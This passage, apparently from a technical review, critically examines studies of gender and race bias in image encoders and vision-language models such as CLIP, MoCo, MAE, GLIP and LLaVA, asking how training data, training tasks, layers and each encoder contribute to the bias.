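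They also compared CLIP with OpenCLIP at the same model size, each trained on 400 million pairs, so the main difference was the source of the data. The abstract says LAION data reduced gender bias and increased race bias, but the body says OpenCLIP had more gender bias. The table supports the body: OpenCLIP was worse on eight of 12 gender comparisons. It was worse on five race comparisons, better on six and equal on one. The source of the data seems to matter, but the study does not show that either source is fairer overall.

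In a study of 43 CLIP models, Wolfe and colleagues found that judgements of traits not visible in a face, such as trustworthiness, resembled people's only in models trained on the largest dataset. They also found that the more widely a society shares a bias, the more strongly it appears in the models. Both findings fit the co-occurrence argument, because a subtle stereotype should take more examples to learn and a widely shared one should appear in many captions. Ghate and colleagues, however, found no significant overall effect of dataset size, so size alone does not reliably predict a model's bias.

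### Training on gender-swapped pictures

All these comparisons use models that others had already trained. Brinkmann and colleagues instead changed the training data, using counterfactual pictures in which a man replaces a woman or the reverse. A program wrote a caption for each ImageNet picture, and the researchers swapped the caption's gendered words, so that "a man in a workshop" became "a woman in a workshop". A second program located the person, and Stable Diffusion painted a new person into that area to match the new caption. This produced 159,393 pictures, about one for every eight in ImageNet.

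The researchers first trained three existing models for one more pass on only the swapped pictures. BEiT, like MAE, learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They then trained MoCo and MAE from scratch, with and without the swapped pictures added to ImageNet. The bias scores are effect sizes that match the iEAT's gender-career test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, indicates how good the embeddings are.

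| Model | Training | d without, with swapped pictures | Accuracy without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | One extra pass | 0.65, 0.45 | 87.5%, 84.8% |
| MoCo | One extra pass | 1.41, 1.39 | 95.1%, 95.1% |
| MAE | One extra pass | 0.59, 0.64 | 89.6%, 89.6% |
| MoCo | From scratch | 1.25, 1.04 | 90.4%, 90.9% |
| MAE | From scratch | 0.50, 0.55 | 82.9%, 71.2% |

Training from scratch lowered MoCo's d by 17% and slightly raised MAE's. If co-occurrence fully explained the bias and the swaps were perfect, it should have removed most of the bias, because every man in a workshop would have a female counterpart. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that the training method affects how a model responds to such data.

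The small changes may also be noise. The paper gives one score for each condition and doesn't report variation between runs. In the newspaper experiment, retraining GloVe on identical text typically changed d by about 0.12. If image encoders vary as much, the changes of 0.02 and 0.05 can't be distinguished from noise, and even the drops of about 0.2 in BEiT and MoCo need to be confirmed with repeated runs. The MAE run from scratch is especially hard to interpret because accuracy fell by almost 12 points, so the swapped pictures damaged the embeddings in general.

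The swaps were probably far from perfect. A picture was included only if its automatic caption mentioned gender. Girrbach and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion has gender biases of its own, so it might give a woman in a workshop different clothes or a different pose from the man she replaces. The new picture would then break one association but reinforce another.

New training data cannot remove an effect that comes from the test pictures. The scores for BEiT and MAE were already close to the untrained network's 0.62, so there may have been little learned bias to remove. MoCo's d was about twice as high, which left it the most room to improve. Its drop after training from scratch is the best evidence here that changing the training pictures changes the bias.

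A better test would follow the newspaper experiment. With the LAION-400M labels, researchers could remove the pictures that most strongly link a word such as "nurse" with one gender, retrain CLIP several times, and compare the results with those from removing the same number of pictures at random. Girrbach and colleagues propose rebalancing the data in a similar way to study race, which would also make up for the shortage of pictures of people who aren't White. The main obstacle is the cost of training CLIP from scratch for every comparison.

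## Separating the effect of the training method from that of the data

Swapping the people in training pictures changes the data but not the training task. Researchers can also keep the pictures fixed and change the task to see whether the bias changes. If co-occurrence fully explained the bias, models trained on the same pictures would have much the same biases. If their biases differ and nothing else about the training differed, the task must matter. Most studies can't easily meet that condition because they compare models that other teams had already trained, each with its own settings.

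### Eleven training tasks on the same pictures

Sirotkin and colleagues compared 11 self-supervised ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet 2012. The training tasks fall into three families, and only the geometric tasks do not depend on what a picture is about. In these, the network predicts how far a picture has been turned (rotation), where one patch lies relative to another (relative location), or how to reorder shuffled tiles (jigsaw). The clustering tasks, ClusterFit and ODC, group the pictures automatically and train the network to predict each picture's group. Contrastive tasks train the network to give altered copies of one picture similar embeddings. They include SimCLR, NPID, two versions of MoCo, and BYOL, although BYOL does not compare copies of different pictures. SwAV mixes clustering with contrastive training.

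In the final embedding, the contrastive networks had 8 to 12 biases out of 39 at p below 0.01, while ODC had two and rotation had none. Relative location, though not contrastive, had about as many as the contrastive networks.

Sirotkin and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the difference by comparing the five contrastive networks with five others and shuffling the group labels. The p value, averaged over significance thresholds from 0 to 0.1, was 0.045. This is modest evidence because it rests on ten networks, two of which are versions of MoCo. The comparison also leaves out SwAV, which has only three to five biases at the 0.01 threshold and would have narrowed the gap if counted as contrastive.

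The counts have problems too. Ten of the 12 biases in the first version of MoCo come from tests on the same 80 photographs of White and Black men and women. An untrained network has about nine biases at the same threshold, so a count of nine is not evidence that a network learned biases from its training. The tests are also one-sided, so the counts leave out strong associations in the unexpected direction. Including them would raise ODC's total from two to six, but the contrastive networks would gain two to five each and still have the most.

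The table shows two individual tests, which are easier to interpret than the counts, and the networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures. The career test uses pictures of 40 men and 40 women, half of them White and half Black. The untrained network shows no significant effect on these pictures, although it did on the original career pictures. An asterisk marks p below 0.01.

| Network | Type of task | Accuracy, % | Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant, d | Men, women; career, family, d |
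|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | – | −0.54 | 0.31 |
| Jigsaw | Geometric | 48.6 | −0.81 | 0.11 |
| Relative location | Geometric | 49.3 | −0.57 | 0.30 |
| Rotation | Geometric | 55.0 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| ClusterFit | Clustering | 53.6 | 0.81* | 0.93* |
| ODC | Clustering | 57.7 | 1.55* | 0.60* |
| SwAV | Clustering and contrastive | 73.9 | 1.50* | 0.65* |
| NPID | Contrastive | 56.6 | 0.79* | 0.93* |
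| MoCo, version 1 | Contrastive | 61.0 | 1.22* | 0.95* |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 66.6 | 1.69* | 1.10* |
| MoCo, version 2 | Contrastive | 67.7 | 1.49* | 0.84* |
| BYOL | Contrastive | 71.6 | 1.81* | 0.69* |
| Supervised | Category labels | 74.1 | 1.73* | 1.03* |

On the career test, every network trained to group or tell apart whole pictures places men closer to career, whether or not the training is contrastive. None of the three geometric networks does so significantly. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that a contrastive loss strengthens chance similarities between pictures of people and pictures of attributes, but that would not explain the clustering results. A simpler explanation is that geometric tasks, such as solving a jigsaw, don't require a network to represent what an office is. Two of the geometric networks also place insects closer than flowers to pleasant pictures, so they may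 lack the career bias because they represent the content of pictures poorly.

Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Rotation is slightly more accurate than ClusterFit and has no career effect, while ClusterFit has one of 0.93. Sirotkin and colleagues likewise found no direct link between accuracy and the number of biases. BYOL and MoCo had more biases than the supervised network, which was more accurate, and relative location had many despite its low accuracy.

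Training time is a more serious confounder. Rotation and relative location made 70 passes through the images, the contrastive networks 200 and ODC 440. Batch size also varied, from 256 to 4,096. But jigsaw and ClusterFit had the same number of passes (105), batch size and base learning rate, and their career effects still differed, at 0.11 and 0.93. This is the most closely controlled comparison in the study, although it includes only one network of each kind.

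### How the associations change from layer to layer

Sirotkin and colleagues also ran the tests at five earlier points in each network. The number and total strength of the biases were high in the first layer, lowest around the third and fourth, and higher again in the fifth for most networks. Their race test compared 40 White and 40 Black people.

| Layer | Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant, d | Men, women; career, family, d | White people, Black people; pleasant, unpleasant, d |
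|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.65 | 0.43 | 1.13 |
| 2 | −0.45 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 4 | −0.40 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Final embedding | 1.69 | 1.10 | 0.45 |

The race effect is largest in the first layer, where the network responds to little more than edges and colours, and it mostly fades with depth. The career effect is small in the second and third layers and grows later, as expected if it depends on recognising clothes and objects. The overall dip in the middle layers could therefore come from one kind of association fading before another appears.

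The race effect in the first layer hardly depends on the training task, ranging from 1.13 to 1.30 across all 12 trained networks, including the supervised one. By the final embedding, it ranges from −0.49 in the supervised network to 1.20 in the one trained on relative location. The task evidently influences how much of the early association remains, which is different from teaching the network a racial stereotype.

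Sirotkin and colleagues suggest choosing a layer partly by its bias. In NPID, classifiers trained on the fifth layer and on the final embedding differ in accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but the combined strength of the detected biases differs by 9%. A 9% difference could easily reverse with other test pictures, so a developer should confirm it on a second set before changing layers.

### Matching views or filling in hidden parts

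Brinkmann and colleagues made a similar comparison with vision transformers. Three of their models (DINO, MoCo and MSN) learn by matching different views of a picture. The other three learn by predicting missing content. MAE and iGPT predict pixels, and BEiT predicts codes that stand for patches. On average, the view-matching models had fewer significant biases at every threshold.

This seems to contradict the finding that contrastive networks have the most biases, but the two studies compared view-matching with different alternatives. Sirotkin and colleagues compared it with geometric and clustering tasks, and Brinkmann and colleagues compared it with reconstruction. View-matching could produce more biases than geometric and clustering tasks but fewer than reconstruction, though the studies can't establish this ranking because they used different network designs and tests.

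The difference between the transformers is also fairly small. The average absolute size of the 15 published effects is 0.61 to 0.64 for the view-matching models and 0.68 to 0.78 for the reconstructing ones. With three models of each kind, a perfect separation like this one would occur by chance one time in 20. Without the skin-tone test and the harmless flower test, the ranges overlap (0.60 to 0.68 and 0.62 to 0.75).

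Brinkmann and colleagues think that reconstruction makes a model copy the statistical patterns of its training pictures, including stereotypes. The skin-tone results suggest a more basic explanation, which is that a model has to keep track of brightness to predict pixels. Brightness is the likely cause of false positives on this test. All three reconstructing models place light skin closer to pleasant pictures, with d between 0.96 and 1.31, and none of the view-matching models does. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that MAE needs no colour distortion in training, and that adding it slightly lowers accuracy. SimCLR, by contrast, needs colour distortion to keep the network from relying on colour.

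The two studies also seem to disagree about layers. Among the transformers, the view-matching models start with about as many biases as the reconstructing models and lose some in later layers, whereas the contrastive ResNets gain biases toward the end. This is probably because the studies used different tests. On the 15 tests that Brinkmann and colleagues used, each contrastive ResNet has two or three significant biases in the first layer and two or three in the final embedding. The late rise comes from the tests of combined race and gender, which the transformer study did not include.

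### Larger models and higher resolution

Brinkmann and colleagues also report that larger models are less biased, based on three sizes each of iGPT and MAE. As model size increases, the average absolute effect falls from 0.78 to 0.64 to 0.53 for iGPT, and goes from 0.74 to 0.76 to 0.63 for MAE. Most of MAE's final drop comes from the weight test, where d falls from 1.64 to 0.40.

Some biases grow with model size even though the average shrinks. From the smallest iGPT to the largest, the career effect doubles from 0.22 to 0.44, and the effect that places Arab-Muslims closer to unpleasant pictures rises from 0.84 to 1.00.

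The evidence on higher resolution has a similar problem. Brinkmann and colleagues tested three versions of BEiT with inputs of 224, 384 and 512 pixels a side, and the average effect fell from 0.82 to 0.76 to 0.69. About four fifths of the total drop comes from the age test, which has six pictures per group and whose effect fell from 1.59 to 0.01. The career effect also fell, from 0.40 to 0.19, but the effect favouring European Americans over African Americans rose from 1.46 to 1.63. Patch size made no consistent difference.

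### Opposite biases from the same data

Brinkmann and colleagues claim that two models can learn opposite biases from the same pictures. In their example, MAE places Native Americans further from pleasant pictures than it places European Americans, while MoCo does the reverse. If they are right, one could not predict even the direction of a model's bias by counting what appears in its dataset.

Brinkmann and colleagues' table doesn't support their example. It gives −1.15 for MAE and −0.66 for MoCo, so both models show bias in the same direction. The test also may not measure pleasantness. They list its attributes as pleasant and unpleasant, but in Steed and Caliskan's original version the attributes are the United States and the rest of the world.

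It is also unclear which models share training data. According to the table's caption, MoCo was trained on ImageNet-1k, also called ImageNet 2012, and the other five models on the much larger ImageNet-21k. The caption is probably wrong about MAE and iGPT. He and colleagues trained MAE on ImageNet-1k, and Steed and Caliskan list ImageNet 2012 as iGPT's training data. MAE and MoCo may therefore share training data.

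Other results in the table do have opposite signs:

| Test | Pictures per target | Models and d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant | 35 | MoCo 1.68, MAE −1.15 |
| European Americans, African Americans; pleasant, unpleasant | 6 | MoCo 1.10, MAE −0.81 |
| Light skin, dark skin; pleasant, unpleasant | 7 | iGPT 1.31, MSN −1.09 |
| European Americans, Native Americans; disputed attributes | 8 | DINO 0.84, MAE −1.15 |

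The flower result is the most reliable because it uses the most pictures, but it does not measure social bias. In the race test, the negative result for MAE could be due to chance. Both skin-tone effects are significant by a rough calculation, but brightness could produce them.

Changes unrelated to the training task can also reverse the results of such small tests. On the race test with six pictures per group, the smallest iGPT has an effect of 0.54 and the largest −0.77. Five of iGPT's 15 effects change sign between those two sizes. Halving DINO's patch size changes its effect on the modern weapon test from −0.77 to 0.41. Even for what appears to be the same large iGPT, Steed and Caliskan report 0.42 on the age test and Brinkmann and colleagues report −0.40, perhaps because they used different layers. A reversal between two training methods is therefore weak evidence that the method matters,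 since results differ as much between sizes of one model.

The ResNets are a better case because they definitely share both their training pictures and their design. On the weight test, with ten pictures per group, the jigsaw network places thin people closer to pleasant pictures (d = 1.45), and the relative-location network places fat people closer (d = −1.45). Each effect is significant in its own direction, so the same data can produce opposite associations, at least for these test pictures. But the untrained network's effect on the same test is 1.88, so the two trained networks may only have learned to treat bright backgrounds differently from each other.

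### How much credit the training method deserves

The career and Arab-Muslim biases are much more stable, since all six transformers share them. But the data alone can't explain the career bias, because the geometric ResNets were also trained on ImageNet and have no significant career effect. The association probably comes from the pictures, and the training task influences whether the embedding contains it.

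The training task can also affect the strength of the bias. In the gender-swap experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, the MoCo model trained from scratch on the ordinary pictures had a career effect two and a half times as large as MAE's. Both models used the same pictures and basic transformer design, so the doubts about the published models' training data don't apply to this comparison. However, MoCo's embeddings were also better for classifying pictures, and each model was trained only once.

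Cosine similarity may also understate what MAE has learned. Kaiming He and colleagues varied the depth of MAE's decoder, the part that rebuilds the picture and is discarded after training. Cutting the decoder from eight blocks to one lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on the unchanged embeddings from 73.5% to 65.5%, but accuracy after retraining the whole network barely changed (from 84.9% to 84.8%). The useful information was evidently still in the encoder, but less accessible in its final output. An association test measures that output directly, so MAE could score low because an association is harder to detect there, and further training for a product might bring it out.

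There is reasonable evidence, mainly from the balanced test on the ResNets, that the training task affects the career association. For race, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that the task affects how much of an early response to colour and brightness reaches the final embedding. Neither result shows whether the task matters more than the data, because each study of tasks used almost the same pictures throughout. Ghate and colleagues found that the dataset predicts bias best, but all 131 of their models learned by matching images with captions, so their study could not compare training tasks.

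A fair comparison would train a network several times with each method, using the same pictures, network design and number of passes, and then test the results on pictures matched for brightness. It should also vary the training pictures under each method, so that the effects of method and data can be measured on the same scale. ResNet-50 and ImageNet are small by current standards, so this would take far less compute than retraining CLIP.

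## Finding which part of a combined model carries the bias

The experiments on data and training tasks tested each model as a whole. Models that combine images and text have a separate part for each, and a developer who can correct only one needs to know which to choose. Researchers have tried three ways to determine how much of the bias comes from each part: changing one input, blocking information inside the model, and retraining one part while the rest stays fixed.

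CLIP shows why the blame may not divide neatly. With every embedding scaled to length 1, the extent to which women's pictures lie closer than men's to "nurse", relative to "doctor", is

gap = (mean image of women − mean image of men) · (text "nurse" − text "doctor")

Suppose the first difference is (0.2, 0) and the second is (0.3, 0.1). The gap is then 0.06. It would fall to zero if the image encoder gave men and women the same average embedding, or if the text encoder's embeddings of "nurse" and "doctor" differed only in the second entry. Each encoder therefore appears responsible for 100% of the bias. The bias arises because the two differences point in similar directions, which depends on both encoders. Neither difference is a fault in itself, since a good encoder should distinguish women from men and nurses from doctors.

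### Changing one input

The earliest experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they used models from around 2019 that process words and parts of a picture together. In such a model, the embedding of the word "lawyer" depends on whether the accompanying picture shows a female or male lawyer. In *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020) used this dependence on the picture to extend the WEAT to two such models, VisualBERT and ViLBERT. They collected 10,228 pictures for the extended test, Grounded-WEAT, mostly from Google Images.

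Let X be words for men and Y words for women. Let Aₓ be career words shown with pictures of men and A_y the same words shown with pictures of women, and likewise for the family words B. The first test uses all the pictures for both groups. The second gives each group only its own pictures:

S = sum over x in X of s(x, Aₓ, Bₓ) − sum over y in Y of s(y, A_y, B_y)

The effect did not shrink much in the second test, which suggests that a picture of a woman at work does little to override a stereotype from language. For single words, the career effect rose from 0.86 to 0.93 in VisualBERT and fell from 1.05 to 0.89 in ViLBERT. ViLBERT's effect for occupations fell from 1.80 to 1.77. Ross and colleagues conclude that language dominates.

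Other results in the study fit that conclusion less well. On the "angry Black woman" stereotype, ViLBERT's effect rose from 0.26 to 1.61 when each group had its own pictures, so the pictures evidently mattered. The second test also compares groups that have different photographs, and any difference between the photographs can add to the effect.

A third test compares pictures that support a stereotype with pictures that contradict it. The main text describes the results as mostly insignificant, but a table caption says that vision plays a significant role. The results seem to depend on the source of the pictures. For occupations, ViLBERT's effects ranged from −0.25 to 0.40 with pictures from Google, and from 1.80 to 1.94 with pictures from Conceptual Captions, a collection it had trained on.

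Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, separated the two inputs more cleanly in a similar model, VL-BERT. They hid the last word of a caption such as "The person is carrying a purse" and recorded the probability the model gave to the hidden word. To test the caption's influence, they changed "person" to "man" or "woman". To test the picture's influence, they kept "person" and used photographs of men or women with the object. The bias score for an object E is

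B(E) = ln [P(E given a woman) / P(E given a man)]

If the model gives "purse" a probability of 20% with a woman and 5% with a man, the score is ln 4, or 1.39. A score of zero means the two probabilities are equal.

Captions and pictures each made the model more likely to predict "purse" and "apron" with women, and "briefcase" and "beer" with men. Srinivasan and Bisk measured the two influences separately, so they did not show that the combined bias exceeds the sum of the two, despite the word "compound" in their title. They also had only six photographs of women and six of men for each object, and a purse might simply be easier to see in the women's photographs.

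Their other comparison comes closer to testing where a bias arose. They took 40 objects that most of ten survey participants considered masculine or feminine, and measured how strongly VL-BERT and BERT, a text-only language model, associated each one with men or women. VL-BERT was given no pictures. Most objects were more strongly associated with men in VL-BERT than in BERT. Training on pictures and captions together had apparently changed the model's associations even when it was given only text.

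Newer models can still rely more on language than on a picture. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), which doesn't concern social bias, reports that strong expectations from the wording can cancel the benefit of visual evidence in models such as Gemma 3. In contrast, *Edu-MMBias* (2026) does study social bias, and reports that GPT-4o showed negligible bias when text described a person but much more when a picture showed the person, especially for race, social class and health. It attributes this difference to pictures bypassing safeguards designed for text. If so, the bias could still come from the language part of the model, because safety training may have taught that part to suppress bias only when a prompt names the group in words.

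### Blocking information inside GLIP

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, studied GLIP, a detector that receives a picture and a written list of objects to find. They measured how often it reported an object that wasn't there, and compared pictures of men with pictures of women:

bias = sum over objects of |false positive rate with men − false positive rate with women|

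The model tended to falsely detect indoor objects such as furniture more often in images with women, and vehicles more often in images with men. The table shows the bias on two image datasets, MSCOCO and PASCAL-SENTENCE, before and after four changes to the model. The last two changes average the model's features for the original input with those for a gender-swapped version.

| Condition | MSCOCO | PASCAL-SENTENCE |
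|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| Person masked in the picture | 0.967 (−32.57%) | 0.664 (−12.98%) |
| "Man" or "woman" replaced by "person" | 1.212 (−15.48%) | 0.720 (−5.64%) |
| Opposite-gender face blended in | 1.118 (−22.04%) | 0.694 (−9.04%) |
| Opposite-gender wording blended in | 1.322 (−7.81%) | 0.754 (−1.18%) |

A fair model would also score above zero, because absolute differences can't cancel out. When Weng and colleagues randomly split pictures of one gender into two halves, the score was 0.278 for men and 0.359 for women on MSCOCO, and 0.341 and 0.381 on PASCAL-SENTENCE. The gender bias on MSCOCO is well above these scores. On PASCAL-SENTENCE, changing the wording moved the score by only 0.043, about the same as the difference between the two random splits.

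They used causal mediation analysis to locate the bias inside the model. They kept the original picture as the input but set the image encoder's attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a picture, to the state they would have if the person were masked. Any change in the bias then had to pass through those heads. This produced about 53% of the effect of masking the person in the input picture.

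Weng and colleagues conclude that the image encoder contributes more to the bias than the text encoder. But masking removes the whole person, including clothes, pose and anything the person is holding. It may also reduce errors in general. Suppose GLIP wrongly reports a handbag in 10% of women's pictures and 6% of men's, and masking removes 30% of the errors for both. The rates become 7% and 4.2%, so the gap shrinks by 30%, but the error rate is still two-thirds higher for women, as it was before masking.

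The change to the text was much milder. GLIP's text is a list of object names, so it contained little gender information to remove, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that this simplicity probably reduced the text's effect. The figures of 32.57% and 15.48% therefore compare the effect of deleting a person with that of changing a word. They show that the picture supplied more of the information behind GLIP's gendered errors in this task, but not that image encoders hold more bias than text encoders. Text encoders might contribute more with full sentences.

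The face test is a fairer comparison because it leaves clothes and surroundings in place. On MSCOCO, the picture still has nearly three times the effect of the text. GLIP's detection score fell only from 46.6 to 46.2, so a general loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain this. However, the test blends in a ready-made photograph, which can change expression and lighting along with gender.

In the part of GLIP that merges image and text features, blocking gender from the image reduced bias more than blocking it from the text, but the difference depended heavily on the dataset. Blocking it from the image cut the bias by 18.13% on MSCOCO and 10.80% on PASCAL-SENTENCE, while blocking it from the text cut the bias by 13.18% and 0.53%. Intervening on both encoders together reduced the bias by more than either intervention alone, but by less than their sum. A bias that depends on the product of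 image and text features would behave this way. For example, separate cuts of 30% and 15% would leave 0.70 × 0.85 of the bias, a total reduction of 40.5% instead of 45%.

### Retraining one part and freezing the rest

In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained either the image part or the text part of a model and left the other unchanged. They took the part whose retraining produced the larger improvement to be the more biased. They compared CLIP with PaliGemma 2, a model that writes text about pictures. Their training examples were captioned celebrity faces that went against stereotypes about beards, smiling, age, glasses and fringes. A second method used about a third of the data, choosing examples by their similarity to the average embedding of such faces.

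They then asked the models to identify the gender of people in workplace pictures. The gender gap is the difference between the accuracy for men and for women. The table gives the gap in scenes with two people, with the average accuracy in brackets.

| Part retrained | CLIP, first method | CLIP, second method | PaliGemma 2, first method | PaliGemma 2, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 (0.56) | 0.30 (0.56) | 0.45 (0.68) | 0.45 (0.68) |
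| Text | 0.17 (0.57) | 0.37 (0.57) | 0.07 (0.75) | 0.23 (0.76) |
| Image | 0.08 (0.58) | 0.29 (0.60) | 0.18 (0.56) | 0.30 (0.65) |
| Both | 0.07 (0.63) | 0.34 (0.61) | 0.10 (0.81) | 0.39 (0.72) |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the image encoder is the more biased part of CLIP and the text part is the more biased part of PaliGemma 2. Both methods in the table give the same ranking, but the second method hardly improved CLIP, and retraining CLIP's text encoder made the gap worse.

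The published starting accuracies for CLIP, 0.41 for men and 0.65 for women, give a gap of 0.24, not the stated 0.30. An accuracy of 0.71 for women would match both the stated gap and the stated average, so 0.65 is probably a misprint. Retraining the image encoder gives the smaller gap either way.

A small gap can also come from a model that no longer works. With a third method, which subtracts the changes produced by training on stereotyped examples, the order for CLIP reverses. The gap is 0.08 after changing the text encoder and 0.33 after changing the image encoder, but the model with the changed text encoder identified only 10% of men and 2% of women correctly. A similar but smaller problem appeared when Kavuri and colleagues retrained PaliGemma 2's image part. The gap narrowed mostly because accuracy for women fell from 0.90 to 0.65, while accuracy for men rose only from 0.45 to 0.47.

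Even a clear result would not show where the bias arose, because in the nurse example, retraining either encoder could bring the gap to zero, whichever one had learned the stereotype. The part that responds best to retraining may have more capacity to change. Kavuri and colleagues suggest this when they point out that PaliGemma 2 has 2.5 billion parameters for text and only 0.5 billion for images. This difference in size would explain why the text part is easier to correct, but not why it would be more biased. The gap also measures unequal error rates, which are a separate problem from biased associations.

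Freezing a part during the original training comes closer to showing where a bias originates than freezing it during a later correction. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) reports that freezing the image encoder while training the chat model LLaVA-NeXT made the model less capable but hardly affected how its over-reliance on text developed. Changes to the encoder at that stage were therefore not the main cause. But the encoder had already been trained, so the experiment can't rule out what it learned earlier as a cause. The experiment also didn't measure social bias, though a researcher could add a gender test to it.

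### Visual and language bias in chat models

Most chat models that accept pictures combine a CLIP-type image encoder with a language model. In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models show the same gender bias when gender comes from a picture as when it comes from words. They generated pictures of people in 177 occupations and used an image editor to change each person's gender. The models then chose between two similar jobs, such as chief executive and executive secretary.

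For the visual test, Xiao and colleagues changed the pictured person's gender and asked about "the person". For the language test, they greyed out the person and changed the gender word in the question. Across 14 models, the two biases were mostly in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.77 across occupations. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which does the reasoning for both kinds of input.

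The image encoder's and language model's biases could agree without a shared source if each had learned independently that most pilots are men and most flight attendants are women. The models' biases also correlated with US labour statistics, at 0.68 on average for the test that changed picture and words together. In nine of the 14 models, changing the picture moved the answers more than changing the word did, so the visual bias was not generally weaker.

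Xiao and colleagues also tested the image encoders outside the chat models, paired with their original text encoders. The biases of seven chat models had an average correlation of only 0.26 with those of the CLIP-type models whose encoders they use. The individual results suggest that the encoders contribute more to the chat models' bias than this low average seems to indicate.

| Chat model | Accuracy in the visual test, % | Correlation with the bias of its CLIP-type model |
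|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 52.2 | 0.00 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 56.1 | 0.19 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 59.9 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 64.0 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 68.8 | 0.41 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.6 | 0.44 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 78.1 | 0.52 |

The smallest LLaVA model did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and its accuracy on a question typically depended on which answer came first, so its choices could hardly correlate with anything. In the three most accurate models, the correlation is between 0.41 and 0.52. This is still below 0.77, but these figures compare individual pairs of jobs and count only changed answers, while the 0.77 averages probabilities over several pairs for each occupation. Averaging removes noise, which tends to raise a correlation. The study therefore doesn't rule out a substantial contribution from the image encoder.

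### Attention heads, single features and layers

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in units smaller than a whole encoder. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, they searched the 384 attention heads of a CLIP-type image encoder for those whose output matched gender words more closely than job names. They replaced each chosen head's output with its average over all pictures, so that the head no longer responded to the individual picture, and had the model classify 25,416 pictures into 42 occupations.

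Doing this to four heads lowered measured gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale of 0 to 1. Replacing four random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average. The effect on how the model labelled doctors was much larger. The original model labelled 78.2% of female doctors and 39.4% of male doctors as nurses. Neutralising the four heads lowered the figure for women to 55.3%, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the improvement.

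The comparison with random heads is a strength of this study, but it is an imperfect control because Yasser and colleagues used the bias measure to choose the selection thresholds and didn't optimise the random heads in the same way. Still, the drop of 0.019 is more than nine times the standard deviation between random sets, so selection alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

The heads carry gender information that affects the model's answers, but 95% of the measured bias remained without them. Accuracy for nurses also fell by 5.4 points because the model labelled more nurses as doctors. For age, neutralising three heads had almost no effect. The study examined only the image encoder, so it can't show that the text encoder contributes less.

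An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, intervened on both sides. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each nonzero entry, called a feature, may stand for something recognisable, such as a woman's face. They switched off the features most specific to each gender and converted the list back into an embedding. The table shows how uneven the gender mix was among the 1,000 faces closest to prompts about occupations, where 0 means an even mix.

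| Part corrected | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| Image | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| Text | 16.2 | 27.6 |
| Both | 19.4 | 25.1 |

Correcting the text works better in one version of CLIP, and correcting the images works better in the other. An and colleagues suggest that image corrections work better at higher resolution, but the two versions also differ in size. This difference in which correction works better is a good reason not to call either encoder the source of CLIP's bias in general.

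A control experiment by An and colleagues weakens the case for specific gender features on the image side. Switching off random features left a gender imbalance of 14.1, almost the same as the 13.9 from switching off the gender features. Most of the reduction must therefore come from passing the embedding through the autoencoder, which loses information. When they used the rebuilt image embedding without mixing in the original, accuracy on a simple ten-category task fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. For age and race, though, switching off the matching features reduced bias more than switching off random ones.

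Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, examined whole layers of chat models. They asked a model whether a photograph showed, for example, a male doctor, then asked again with "female" in place of "male". While the model processed the second question, they partly replaced one layer's output with that layer's output from the first, and measured how much of the change in the answer depended on that layer. In the smaller LLaVA 1.5 model, the deepest language layer they list accounted for about 65% of the change on one picture collection, compared with about 35% for the image layers.

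Only the question changed between the two cases, while the photograph stayed the same. This design favours the language layers, so the result doesn't show that gender bias comes from language. The 35% is also puzzling, because LLaVA's image encoder doesn't receive the question. Its output should be identical in both cases, and replacing it should change nothing. In InstructBLIP, another chat model, the image layers did have almost no effect, but this reversed when the question didn't mention an occupation.

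Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the sensitive layers are good places to correct bias. They weakened six layers of LLaVA 1.5 one at a time and found a correlation of only 0.33 between a layer's sensitivity and the change in the bias score. With six layers, that is indistinguishable from no relationship. Weakening the second most sensitive layer barely changed the score, while weakening the image layers changed it a lot. They warn that this large change may reflect damage to the model's vision instead of less bias.

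*ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, presents a correction that makes the model's text draw more on the picture. They report that it raised LLaVA's gender score on MSCOCO from 0.67 to almost 1. But the scoring rule, as printed, gives 1 for naming the wrong gender and 0 for the right one, while the paper treats a score near 1 as ideal, so it is unclear what improved.

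A developer cannot tell from these maps in advance which correction will work. The most direct way to find out is to correct each part of the specific model separately, use random changes of the same size as a control, and report the bias along with the accuracy for each group.

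## Checking whether embedding bias reaches decisions

Association tests measure embedding bias, but users encounter downstream bias, which is a difference in how a finished system treats groups. For example, an image search might show mostly men for "doctor", or a captioning program might get women's jobs wrong more often than men's.

### How a bias can disappear or appear

In the simplest product, a developer leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a new last layer. With w as that layer's list of weights, the average gap between men's and women's scores is

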